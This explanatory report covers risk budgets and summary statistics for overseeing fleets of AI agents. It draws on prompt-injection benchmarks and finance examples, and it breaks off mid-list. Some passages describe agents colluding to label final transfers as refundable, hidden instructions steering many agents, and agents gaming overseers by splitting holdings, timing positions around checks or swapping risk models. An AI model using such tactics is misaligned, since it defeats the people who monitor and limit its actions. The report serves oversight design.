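The ledger guarantees that the declared charges will not add up to more than the budget. For this, it needs reliable identification of the agents and a single consistent total, even if the system crashes or repeats a request. It does not guarantee that the firm's actual losses will stay within the budget. That also depends on the charges, and in further tests the researchers made them wrong on purpose:

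| What went wrong | Runs over the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges were half the correct amount | 32% |
| Agents working together passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event cut average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, but with higher charges after five time steps | 39% |

The 77% comes from an attack in which agents tried to move $1.5 million in small pieces. With correct charges, they could move $459,000 within the budget, however finely they split the transfer. With the false label, they could move $1.0 million. The registry is supposed to prevent false labels, so the budget's effectiveness depends heavily on the registry and on whoever writes its rules.

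In the shared-event case, losses can exceed the tolerance even though nobody lies. When each order is charged at 52% of its value, a $250,000 budget allows about $481,000 of orders. The firm would lose around $120,000 of that with the usual recovery. If recovery fell to 25% for every order, it would lose around $361,000, while the ledger would still show $250,000. In the simulation, only orders placed during the event had the lower recovery. On these averages, losses exceed the tolerance once those orders make up about 54% of the total.

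Raising the charges during the event helps only if the system detects the event almost immediately. Detecting it ten time steps late was no better than never detecting it, probably because the agents propose about 25 orders in ten steps, for total charges of almost $200,000 at the typical order size. By the time the charges go up, most of the budget has been used.

A 95% estimate has another weakness, which the purchasing simulation does not test. As with the loans that had a 4% chance of default, the 95% value at risk (VaR) of a rare but ruinous action can be zero. A budget that counted the action as zero would let the agent repeat it without limit. Chen's method is less affected, because dividing a small chance of failure among many actions makes the level for each much stricter. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that expected shortfall (ES) could replace VaR in their design. That would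 be a clear improvement for rare and severe losses.

Charging too much is a safer mistake than charging too little. When the researchers set charges at four times the correct amount, the fleet could carry out only 5% of orders by value. The firm would soon notice this and could correct it, but charges that are too low look normal until losses occur.

### The cost of refused work

In the main simulation, the shared budget allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Once the budget ran out, the agents could do almost nothing until the next period. The simulation does not estimate what the refused orders were worth. Buying before a price rise may have been a good decision for each product line, so some refusals may have cost the firm money.

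A larger budget allows more orders but can raise the risk of losses above the firm's tolerance. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine orders. Doubling it let through more of the orders during the alert, but losses exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. Because the charges are set cautiously, a firm might reasonably choose a budget somewhat above its tolerance, but the risk began to rise at about 1.5 times the tolerance.

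One agent or team can also use up the shared budget, leaving none for others. In one test, a group of misbehaving agents cut a neighbouring group's completed work to 48%. Giving each group its own budget within the shared one raised this to 89%.

Another remedy is to let an authority approve a limited number of extra actions. Fifty approvals per period restored 93% of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure. The researchers do not count approved exposure as a breach, since the firm chose to accept it. This makes sense if the approver thinks about each request, but approval does not make the extra exposure safer if it is as automatic as it was for most of Anthropic's testers.

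Charging each action to the budget according to its type allows more work than adding up the face value of every action. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, the budget with separate charges let through 1.8 times as much by value as a face-value cap. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of purchase became more alike.

### Do agents really act together?

The purchasing simulation assumes that one event can affect the whole fleet. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. About 22% of the tool calls had external effects, such as payments or deletions.

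Across 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, which external effect occurred depended on the task far more than it would if each agent acted independently. But agents that attempt the same refund task should all issue a refund if they do it correctly, and agents in a real fleet usually have different tasks, so this is limited evidence about real fleets.

The AgentDojo results are more relevant. The agents had different tasks but came across the same malicious instruction, hidden in material they had to read. The results cover 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs. On average, the same external effect followed in 84% of the runs, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. This shows that one piece of text can make many agents do the same thing. It does not show how often such events happen, because the benchmark exposes agents to attacks deliberately.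 The benchmark also has no data on money lost or recovered.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show why a larger fleet would not dilute this kind of risk. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity, and the paper is a preliminary one with illustrative numbers. Suppose all the agents share a fault that occurs with probability p and then costs M per agent, in addition to independent losses that average μ. If p is no greater than 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows, the ES of the average loss per agent approaches:

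M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

If a shared fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring and costs $10,000 per agent, the formula gives $5,000 per agent plus μ at the 99% level, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Without the shared fault, it would give only μ, because the independent losses average out. The result can be larger if agents also respond to each other. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, it doubles when each agent passes on half of the average harm among its peers.

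Using models from several companies may not reduce the shared risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports experiments in simulated financial markets in which two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. It is unknown whether this is also true outside simulated markets, but an overseer should not assume that a mix of suppliers makes the losses independent.

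A simpler protection is to also limit the total face value of actions that one event could affect. For purchases, the firm cannot lose more than it paid, so a face-value limit of $250,000 would cap the loss even if the firm recovered nothing or an agent lied about refunds. This limit would also block much more work, so it makes sense to apply it only to groups of actions with an obvious common cause, such as orders from one supplier. The overseer has to define these groups in advance, and an event that affects several groups could still cause a larger loss.

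## What can an accurate summary hide?

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared budget allowed losses when the charges were wrong. A summary can also mislead an overseer when every entry in the ledger is correct and nobody is trying to hide anything, because many different ledgers produce the same number and some are far more dangerous than others.

### Small gains and a rare large loss

Suppose an agent sells options every day. On 99.5% of days it gains $1,000, and on the other 0.5% the market falls sharply and it loses $150,000. It averages a gain of $245 a day, so the strategy might suit a principal who can afford the occasional loss, but a single loss would ruin a firm that has only $100,000.

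The 99% VaR is −$1,000, meaning a gain of $1,000, because the agent makes money on more than 99% of days. This figure is correct but does not reflect the rare loss, while the 99% ES does. In the worst 1% of days, the agent loses $150,000 half the time and gains $1,000 the other half:

ES = (0.5 × $150,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $74,500

The HHI doesn't show whether the agent has bought or sold options. If the agent trades options on ten companies' shares in equal amounts, the HHI is 0.10 either way, although a buyer can lose only the premiums and a seller can lose more.

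ES works in this example because the probabilities are known. An analyst usually has to estimate them. The agent has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of going 100 days without a large loss, and an ES estimated from those 100 days would be a gain of $1,000, the same as the VaR. The record would look the same if the rare loss were $300,000, even though the agent would then lose an average of $505 a day.

Waiting for more data takes too long. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. An analyst would need 475 years of data to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point. By the same formula, estimating the agent's 0.5% daily chance with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take 4,975 trading days, or about 20 years.

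Lo also invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold put options on the S&P 500. It would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999, with a gain in every year. The economics blog Econbrowser points out that a fund like this can have a very impressive record as long as no rare disaster happens. A finance course page, *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, works through a similar fund. In the cases where that fund did not go bust, its average return was 25.1% and its 99% ES was a loss of 37.2%. Here the ES gives some warning, but it excludes the cases where the fund went bust, which an investor would most want to know about.

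Overseers can make the problem worse by looking only at agents that are still running. Suppose a firm starts 100 of these option-selling agents, their losses are independent, and the firm shuts down any agent with a large loss. After 100 days, about 61 agents remain, all with perfect records. Lo calls this survivorship bias and shows that it also affects picking the best performer. Among 30 funds with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio (a measure of return per unit of risk) is zero, the best would show a ratio of 2.04 on average. A report on a fleet should therefore include the results of agents that the firm has shut down.

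One way to get more information than a clean record provides is to measure near misses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes earlier work that scored each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, then used the scores to forecast the worst failures after deployment. This can work even when no test input causes a failure. But the forecast tends to be too low if the tests lack some rare kind of input, and no forecaster can predict scores on rare inputs if scores on common ones carry little information about them.

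An overseer can also calculate the loss under a stated condition. In Lo's example, a portfolio has a VaR of $10 million for the coming week. An investor might learn more from knowing that the VaR is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by at least 5% and $1 million otherwise. For the option-selling agent, the overseer could ask what today's holdings would lose if the market fell by 20%. The overseer can answer this without knowing how likely such a fall is, even if the agent's record doesn't include a market fall.

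### How an average dilutes a rare class

An average over many kinds of action can hide failures in one kind, even if they happen every week. Similarly, a medical image-reading system can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the hidden failure can be when agents use tools. A tool call has several fields, such as the account and the amount when an agent pays an invoice. The paper sorts fields into roles, including targets (where an action goes), credentials, commands and content. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably affect the content of a reply, but it should never change the account that receives a payment. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes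 and the system lets the change through.

Let p be the share of all fields that belong to one role, and V the violation rate in that role. The role contributes p × V to the overall rate, and no other role can contribute less than zero. If the overall rate is at most a, then:

V ≤ a / p

Targets made up about 12% of fields in the data, so an overall violation limit of 1% allows a violation rate of up to about 8% among targets. If a role makes up only 1% of fields, every field in that role could be wrong without breaking the limit.

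This is only an upper bound, and the failures might be spread evenly, but a controller that observes only the overall rate cannot tell whether they are. Suppose every tool call has ten fields, one of which is a target, and an attacker has changed exactly one field in 5% of the calls. Suppose also that the attacker always changes part of a message in one case and always the target in another, and that the controller's risk scores do not distinguish the two cases. If the controller lets everything through, the violation rate across all fields is 0.5% in both cases, but the rate among targets is 0% in the first and 5% in the second.

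The controller receives the same information in both situations, so it must act the same way in both. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% among targets, it has to keep the overall rate at or below 0.1%, which is the limit multiplied by p. It then has to refuse as much legitimate work in the first situation as in the second, even though no target is ever at risk in the first. Rahman and colleagues prove this for any role and any controller that learns only from overall results.

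### Tests on recorded attacks

The researchers tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo and from InjecAgent, another benchmark in which agents come across hidden malicious instructions. On InjecAgent, with an overall limit of 10%, the system had a violation rate of 2.9% across all fields, but it let through every attacked target. With a separate limit for targets, it let none through.

The AgentDojo result is less dramatic. With GPT-4o and an overall limit of 10%, the violation rate among targets was 10.5%, compared with 0% under separate limits. The 10.5% comes from a single split of the data into calibration and test sets. In another of the paper's analyses, the average rate over 20 splits is 5.0% for the same model and limit.

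A closer comparison gave every method the same goal, a rate of at most 1% among targets. Four methods used one threshold for all fields, and three of these gave extra weight to risky or rare fields. All four exceeded 1% on at least one of the six models, and the worst rate was 21.2%. Separate limits kept the rate at 0.3% or below for every model.

Separate limits also blocked much more legitimate work:

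| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless fields changed or blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| Separate limits | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% |

The completion rates assume that the system rejects any tool call with a suspicious field. If it instead restores the field to a trusted value, separate limits allow 25.2% of tasks and the overall limit allows 35.0%. Part of the difference arises because the limit for targets, at 1% or 2%, was stricter than the overall limit of 10%. The researchers replayed old runs without letting the agents respond to a block, so completion rates in live use could differ.

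Most of the safety gain seems to come from separating the roles, and less from the statistical method. The researchers set thresholds on one set of attacks and models, then tried them unchanged on eight others. Plain fixed thresholds for each role and the statistical method both stayed within a 2% limit every time. The statistical method helped more when the researchers reset the thresholds for the new conditions.

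### How much data a separate limit needs

Rahman and colleagues choose each role's threshold from a sample of n fields for which they know whether a violation occurred. They use the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

(violations let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Even with no violations, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so this is the lowest limit the sample can support. Five fields support a limit of 16.7%, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. Each model had between 145 and 531 targets, which was enough. Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 in any sample. The lowest limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

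The formula controls the violation rate on average over possible samples. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the rate in one role is below 1% needs about 300 fields without a violation. The researchers had about 91 credential fields across all six models.

The paper's solution is to pool credentials with targets and commands and set one limit for the group. It found no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the group's average, which can again hide a failure among credentials. An overseer with very few examples of some action should say so in the report and consider requiring approval each time the action comes up, instead of relying on a rate.

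A separate limit can also hide failures if attacks are rare. In the AgentDojo data, attackers had tried to change about 91% of the targets. If they had tried to change only 1%, as might happen in ordinary use, a system that let every attack through would have a violation rate of 1% among targets and would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore also report the rate among attacked fields alone. That figure is probably more useful to a firm testing its own agents, because it does not fall when attacks become less frequent.

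### Averages that depend on the mix

A total can also rise or fall when nothing has become safer or more dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 reports of problems with AI agents, of which 38% involved actual harm. Almost all of that figure depends on where the reports came from:

| Source of the report | Reports | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in real use and safety failures | 202 | 179 (89%) |
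| Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 (2%) |

If researchers had submitted twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same 2% rate of harm, the overall figure would have dropped to about 24%. The registry warns against reading 38% as the risk of deploying an agent. An overseer has the same problem when an agent takes on more harmless work, because the agent's rate of damaging actions falls even if it does just as much damage as before.

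Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving the most serious failures out of the average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but average only the first three into an overall score. They exclude safety because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

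The safety score has a milder version of the same weakness. It is calculated by multiplying the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate frequency and severity separately, and an overseer would need both to tell these two agents apart.

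### Two fleets of trading agents

The fullest record of these problems among trading agents is *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for the company that ran both fleets in the study, so most of the figures are the operator's own. The company publishes summary data, and a public dashboard covers the first fleet, but outsiders cannot inspect the second fleet's raw records. The paper does report that the agents lost money, and it lists three earlier results that the researchers retracted.

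| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Accounts | 3,505 funded, 3,454 active | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at once |
| Assets | 12 speculative tokens | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly simulated, with some real money |

Perpetual futures are contracts that follow the price of an asset and have no expiry date. Most DXAP accounts started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six of the 19 users also traded with real money, in positions worth between $14 and $2,000. The researchers analysed the real and simulated accounts together.

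DXAP agents traded with leverage, which lets a small deposit control a larger position. With leverage of 5, a deposit of $1,000 controls $5,000, and a price fall of about 20% uses up the deposit. Shortly before that happens, the exchange liquidates the position (closes it by force). The simulation let losses run about twice as far as the real exchange would, so real accounts would have been liquidated more often and sooner.

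#### Liquidations in one group

Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross losses. A median would not show these losses.

The liquidations were also concentrated in one combination of settings. Agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading frequency set to the maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. Their liquidation rate was about 18%, compared with about 1.4% for the other agents. Under the dilution formula, a group with 11% of the positions could have a rate as high as 29% when the overall rate is 3.2%.

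A breakdown by asset might not have revealed the pattern, and a breakdown by strategy would have revealed only part of it. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Counting all trend followers together gives a liquidation rate of about one in nine, which makes the dangerous group look safer than it was and the lower-frequency agents look much worse. The overseer would have needed the rate for each combination of strategy and frequency.

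Chance is unlikely to explain a result this large, even though eight strategies and five frequency settings make 40 combinations, one of which will look bad by chance. The result held up in a comparison of positions opened on the same day, and the liquidations came from 70 agents, not one or two. The data do not show that the settings caused the liquidations, because users who choose the most frequent trading may also prefer riskier trades.

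#### The same leverage in every market

The researchers sorted the same 6,400 positions into six bands according to how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours. The median leverage was 5.0 in every band, although prices in the top band varied 5.7 times as much as in the bottom one. Here are the two extremes, with the one-hour VaR calculated for a $1,000 deposit on the assumption of normally distributed returns:

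| | Calmest band | Wildest band |
|---|---|---|
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Typical hourly price variation | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| One-hour 99% VaR | $36 | $204 |
| Liquidation rate | 0.7% | 4.3% |

An overseer who tracked leverage would have seen a constant number even though a position's risk depended heavily on the asset. VaR would have shown the difference, as would leverage multiplied by recent price variation. But the liquidation rate was highest in the third band, at 4.6%, rather than rising steadily from band to band, so price variation is not the only factor.

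Leverage can also mean two different things. Over four days in August, the median leverage that DXAP agents chose for a position was 5.0, which indicates how easily the exchange might liquidate the position. The median agent's position was worth only 0.096 times the money in its account, which indicates how much of the account was at stake. An overseer who received only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the other.

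The agents often calculated the danger themselves, but they opened positions of the same size whether or not they did. They stated how far the price was from liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and those positions were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

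#### Portfolios that became alike

In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, and purchases peaked at 441 a minute. A count of accounts buying each token, updated every few minutes, would have revealed the rush while it was happening.

Another accurate figure makes the market look calmer. In their earlier paper on DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token. But a period with 400 purchases and a single sale would count. The difference between the amounts bought and sold would better show whether agents were all moving in one direction.

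Agents also sold together. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. Xia and colleagues warn that stop-loss limits could add to this kind of selling, because many agents might reach their limits at once. Each limit would still look sensible in its own account's report.

The agents' portfolios became more alike over the 21 days. The researchers measured the overlap between two portfolios by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in either. If two agents hold four tokens each and have two in common, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The average overlap across all pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

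The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of each account does not show whether several agents hold the same assets. Suppose six agents have accounts of equal size, and each splits its money equally between two tokens. Every account has an HHI of 0.50, whether the agents hold twelve different tokens or the same two. The HHI of the combined portfolio is 0.08 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. An overseer of a fleet should therefore calculate the index for the fleet as well as for each agent.

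The overlap measure leaves out amounts, so a holding worth a few cents counts as much as one worth thousands of dollars. The organisers also occasionally removed the weakest token, which left agents with fewer to choose from. Some of the increase in overlap may have come from this rather than from a change in the agents' behaviour.

#### Most of the money came back

Users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited in DX Terminal Pro, which suggests a modest loss overall. But only 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit, and the median return was 0.492, which presumably means the typical account lost about half its value. The paper does not explain the difference. A few large accounts may have deposited much of the ether and lost little of it. If one person deposits $900 and loses nothing, while nine others deposit $10 each and lose half, the group gets back 95% of its money.

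The 92% may be the right figure for the platform, since it measures the total loss. Most users would learn more from the median. An overseer responsible for many principals should see both, and probably also the return of the worst-performing tenth of accounts.

### Agents that fail under the same condition

Counting the agents in a fleet can overstate how much protection they provide. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Under the formula for equal holdings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.68.

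Tests under normal conditions may not reveal how the agents fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market for one asset whose true value the researchers controlled. When AI traders read ordinary commentary with mixed messages, all their orders pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. The average gap between the price and the true value grew to between five and seven times the baseline.

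The simulation had only three runs per condition, and the misleading commentary was unusually persistent and one-sided. It still shows why an average over mostly normal days is a poor guide to a day when everyone reads the same false report. As with Lo's portfolio, the overseer needs a separate result for the bad condition.

Some shared risks are outside the firm's ledger. A trading strategy may become riskier because other firms use the same news and similar models. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that a firm could correctly approve its own strategy and controls and still have no way to detect this. No breakdown of the firm's own data would reveal the risk, so someone with access to several firms' records, such as an exchange or a regulator, would have to look for it.

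### Which breakdowns to report with a total

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks had trouble breaking down their totals. Many could not quickly identify concentrations across business lines and legal entities, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. The principles ask banks to have data available by business line, legal entity, asset type, industry, region and other groupings, as Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 239* explains.

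For AI agents, the most useful groupings are probably:

- the type of action, with irreversible actions and changes to payment details or credentials kept separate;
- the thing that could fail, such as an issuer, an exchange, a supplier or a model;
- the agent's settings, including combinations of settings that affect how much risk it takes;
- the conditions at the time, such as calm or volatile markets;
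- the principal, if the agents act for more than one.

Each group needs a count as well as a rate. Without counts, a report shows 0% both for no failures in 5,000 deletions, which is good evidence, and for no failures in five, which is almost none. When losses vary widely, each rate also needs at least one dollar figure, preferably both the expected shortfall (ES) and the largest possible loss.

An overseer cannot read every breakdown each day, and reading more of them produces more false alarms. If a firm checks 40 independent groups and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 33%. A practical compromise is to report the total with the worst group under each heading and keep the full tables available for investigation. For DXAP, the regular report could have shown that the exchange had liquidated 3.2% of positions overall, and about 18% of the roughly 700 held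 by trend-following agents on the highest frequency setting.

The worst group in a single report will often be a small one that had bad luck. The overseer can require a minimum number of actions before a group is ranked, or check whether the same group is still the worst in the next period. Neither precaution suits actions that could ruin the principal. The report should list those individually, even if there has been only one.

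## How is a summary gamed once it becomes a target?

The figures in the last section were misleading even though no one was trying to improve them. Once an overseer sets a limit on a figure, or ranks agents by it, the people who build and run an agent have a reason to lower it. There are often easier ways to do that than reducing the exposure. An agent that searches for profitable trades within a limit may also find these ways, without intending to deceive anyone.

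Most of these methods change one of five things:

- the grouping, by recording one holding as several or spreading it over several accounts;
- the label, by putting an asset or action in a class that counts for less;
- the moment of measurement, by shrinking a position just before the check;
- the model that turns the ledger into an estimate of loss;
- the shape of the losses, by accepting a rare and very large loss in exchange for fewer moderate ones.

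Changing the shape of the losses is the hardest method to prevent, because every entry and calculation can be correct. It is also the one economists have studied most closely.

### Splitting a holding

Suppose the agent with the five-asset ledger records its $40,000 of asset A as four entries of $10,000, perhaps because it keeps the asset in four wallets:

| Measure | A as one entry | A as four entries |
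|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 40% | 30% |
| Top-two share | 70% | 40% |
| HHI | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Effective number, HHI | 3.57 | 6.25 |
| Effective number, entropy | 4.13 | 7.19 |
| Loss if A becomes worthless | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Splitting a share p into m equal parts cuts its contribution to the HHI from p² to p²/m, so the contribution of A falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Splitting A alone cannot bring the index below 0.12, the contribution of the other four assets, but the agent can split B as well.

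Whether estimates of loss change depends on the risk model. If the model applies A's price history to all four entries, VaR and ES stay the same. If it treats the entries as four unrelated assets, it halves the estimated standard deviation of the loss on A.

An overseer can easily merge identical entries before calculating anything. Merging is harder when the agent holds A in different forms, such as a fund that owns A or a futures contract on it. The overseer then has to group holdings by economic substance, by finding which entries would lose value if A failed and adding up how much each would lose. A futures contract on $10,000 of A counts as $10,000, even if the deposit behind it is only $2,000. The Basel rules on connected borrowers follow the same logic, and their "unknown client" category removes the incentive to obscure holdings.

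Grouping accounts fails if nobody can see all of them. Archegos Capital Management, an American family investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 after betting heavily on a few companies. It used total return swaps, contracts under which a bank passes on a share's gains and losses to a client who doesn't own the share. Archegos held swaps on the same companies with several banks, and each bank could see only its own contracts. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2022 complaint, the firm's exposure grew from about $10 billion to $160 billion in a year.

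Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos. The investigation its board commissioned found that staff had seen Archegos exceed the bank's limits on its own exposure and had not acted firmly enough, so it did not blame the loss on missing information alone. A combined ledger would have shown the banks a larger problem, but they would still have had to respond to it.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a principal whose agents trade through several exchanges. The principal can work out its overall concentration from its own records, but no single exchange can. The overseer should therefore calculate the index from the principal's combined accounts and treat the omission of any account as a breach.

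### Labels, timing and models

A false label can do as much damage as a split, as happened in the fleet simulation when agents passed off final transfers as refundable. Someone other than the agent should therefore assign the labels. Classes that count as zero need the most attention, because moving an action into one of them removes it from the total.

An agent can game a summary if it knows when the overseer will measure. Suppose the overseer calculates the HHI only at midnight. The agent could hold everything in asset A during the day, switch to the five-asset mix just before midnight and switch back afterwards. The report would show 0.28, though the index was 1 for almost the whole day. Each switch requires $60,000 of sales and $60,000 of purchases, so with fees of 0.1% the two daily switches would cost $240. A cap of $10,000 on each day's orders would make them impossible, which is a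 good reason to keep simple limits alongside more refined ones.

Unannounced checks make this kind of timing risky. If an agent is over its limit a tenth of the time, a single check at a random moment each day has a 10% chance of catching it. Over 30 days, the chance that at least one check catches it is 96%. The agent must not be able to predict the check, so the overseer should take the data from the exchange rather than ask the agent for it.

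For concentration, recalculating the index after every trade is better than checking at random, and it takes almost no computation. Random checks are more useful for work that takes more effort, such as revaluing assets that rarely trade.

Changing the risk model can bring a portfolio within its limit without any trade. Kou and Peng's fat-tailed model gave a 99% expected shortfall 18% higher than their normal model did, so switching to the normal model would let an agent hold 18% more shares under the same limit.

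In the best-known example, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was over its VaR limit in January 2012, mainly because of a portfolio of credit derivatives. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's reported VaR by about half. The office then added to its positions, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had copied data into the model's spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved its result.

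The error may well have been honest, but a desk is likely to scrutinize a new model less if it brings the desk back under its limit than if it pushes the desk over. An overseer can reduce this bias by running the old and new models side by side for a while and using the higher of the two risk figures. The report should also show how much of any change in VaR came from trades and how much came from the model.

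### How a VaR limit can enlarge the worst loss

The remaining method works even when the labels are accurate, the trades are not specially timed and the model is sound. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an ordinary investor who dislikes risk and wants the best final result that a VaR limit allows. The investor can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs at market prices. Under the limit, the probability that final wealth falls below a chosen floor must be at most α.

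A simplified version with three outcomes shows what happens. The investor has $100,000 and gets the same benefit from a 10% gain at any level of wealth (economists call this logarithmic utility). The investor can buy $1 payable only in a given outcome:

| Outcome | Probability | Price of $1 in that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $0.68 |
| Poor | 19% | $0.285 |
| Worst | 1% | $0.035 |

In the worst outcome, $1 costs 3.5 times its expected value. Protection against disasters tends to be expensive like this because it pays out when money is scarce. Suppose the floor is $90,000 and α is 1%, so the 99% VaR must not exceed $10,000. These are the investor's best choices without a limit, with the VaR limit, and with an alternative described below:

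| Outcome | No limit | VaR limit | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +$17,647 | +$7,988 | +$6,176 |
| Poor | −$33,333 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Worst | −$71,429 | −$73,774 | −$38,571 |

To comply with the VaR limit, the investor has to raise the result in the poor outcome to the floor. The money for this comes from both of the other outcomes. The VaR falls from $33,333 to $10,000, but the worst loss rises by $2,345.

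In this example, most principals would probably accept a 3% larger worst loss in return for a much better result in the poor outcome. The effect matters more when the worst loss would bankrupt the firm or when other people would have to cover it.

In the full model, Basak and Shapiro prove that the investor protects against moderately bad outcomes but not against the worst ones, whose total probability is exactly α. The set of unprotected outcomes depends only on α and market prices, not on the investor's wealth or taste for risk. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, the expected loss in those outcomes is at least as large as it would be without a limit.

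The limit can also increase risk-taking before the deadline. While the investor could still finish on either side of the floor, they may hold considerably more in shares than an investor with no limit, in the hope of reaching the floor. An overseer who judges an agent by its month-end position should therefore expect the most risk-taking when the agent is near the limit with little time left.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the size of losses below the floor as well as their probability. Their measure is the market price of insurance that would make up any shortfall. In the example, this insurance would cost $8,800 without a limit and $2,232 with the VaR limit. If the overseer caps it at $1,000, the investor has to cut the worst loss to $38,571 and accept a smaller gain in the good outcome.

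Later models qualify the criticism of VaR. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the investor moved towards protecting every outcome, which eased the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg modelled the whole market, where investors with VaR limits tended to reduce volatility but in some cases made extreme losses more likely. Basak and Shapiro found that such investors reduced volatility in rising markets but increased it in falling ones. These results all come from theoretical models and don't show how often real limits have had these effects.

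### Traders who are indifferent to very large losses

The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model dislikes each extra dollar of loss more than the one before. Many people who trade with other people's money have less reason to feel this way, because a trader would lose their job whether they lost $100 million of a bank's money or $1 billion.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, asked whether VaR and ES limits can restrain such a trader. They used an S-shaped utility function, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A typical version is:

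u(x) = x^γ for a gain x, and −λ|x|^γ for a loss

If γ is between 0 and 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, for both gains and losses. With γ = 0.5, a loss has to be 100 times as large to feel 10 times as bad. The number λ can make losses count for more than gains of the same size, but each extra dollar lost still matters less than the one before.

Suppose the trader has a 99% ES limit of $5,000 and chooses trades that nearly always gain $1,000. The trader can then choose between a large loss that is rare and an even larger one that is rarer still. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 2, three of the possibilities are:

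| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 99% ES | Trader's expected utility | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $59,000 | $5,000 | 31.1 | 3.5 million |
| 0.01% | $599,000 | $5,000 | 31.5 | 36 million |
| 0.001% | $5,999,000 | $5,000 | 31.6 | 360 million |

All three comply with the limit, and each has a 99% VaR that is a gain of $1,000. The trader prefers the last one, but a risk manager who thinks losses become more serious as they grow, and so looks at the average squared loss, would consider the last one about a hundred times worse than the first.

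The trader is in effect selling insurance against disasters. The expected payout is about $60 in each case, but the premium depends on the market price. Armstrong and Brigo assume that the price of protection, relative to the probability of the disaster, rises without limit as the disasters become more extreme. The trader can therefore collect an ever larger premium for the same expected payout and use it to finance any gain in normal times. They prove that the trader can get as close to the highest possible utility with the ES limit as without it. A VaR limit is weaker than an ES limit at the same level, so it doesn't reduce the utility the trader can approach either.

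The proof needs several conditions:

- the trader's dislike of losses grows more slowly than the losses themselves;
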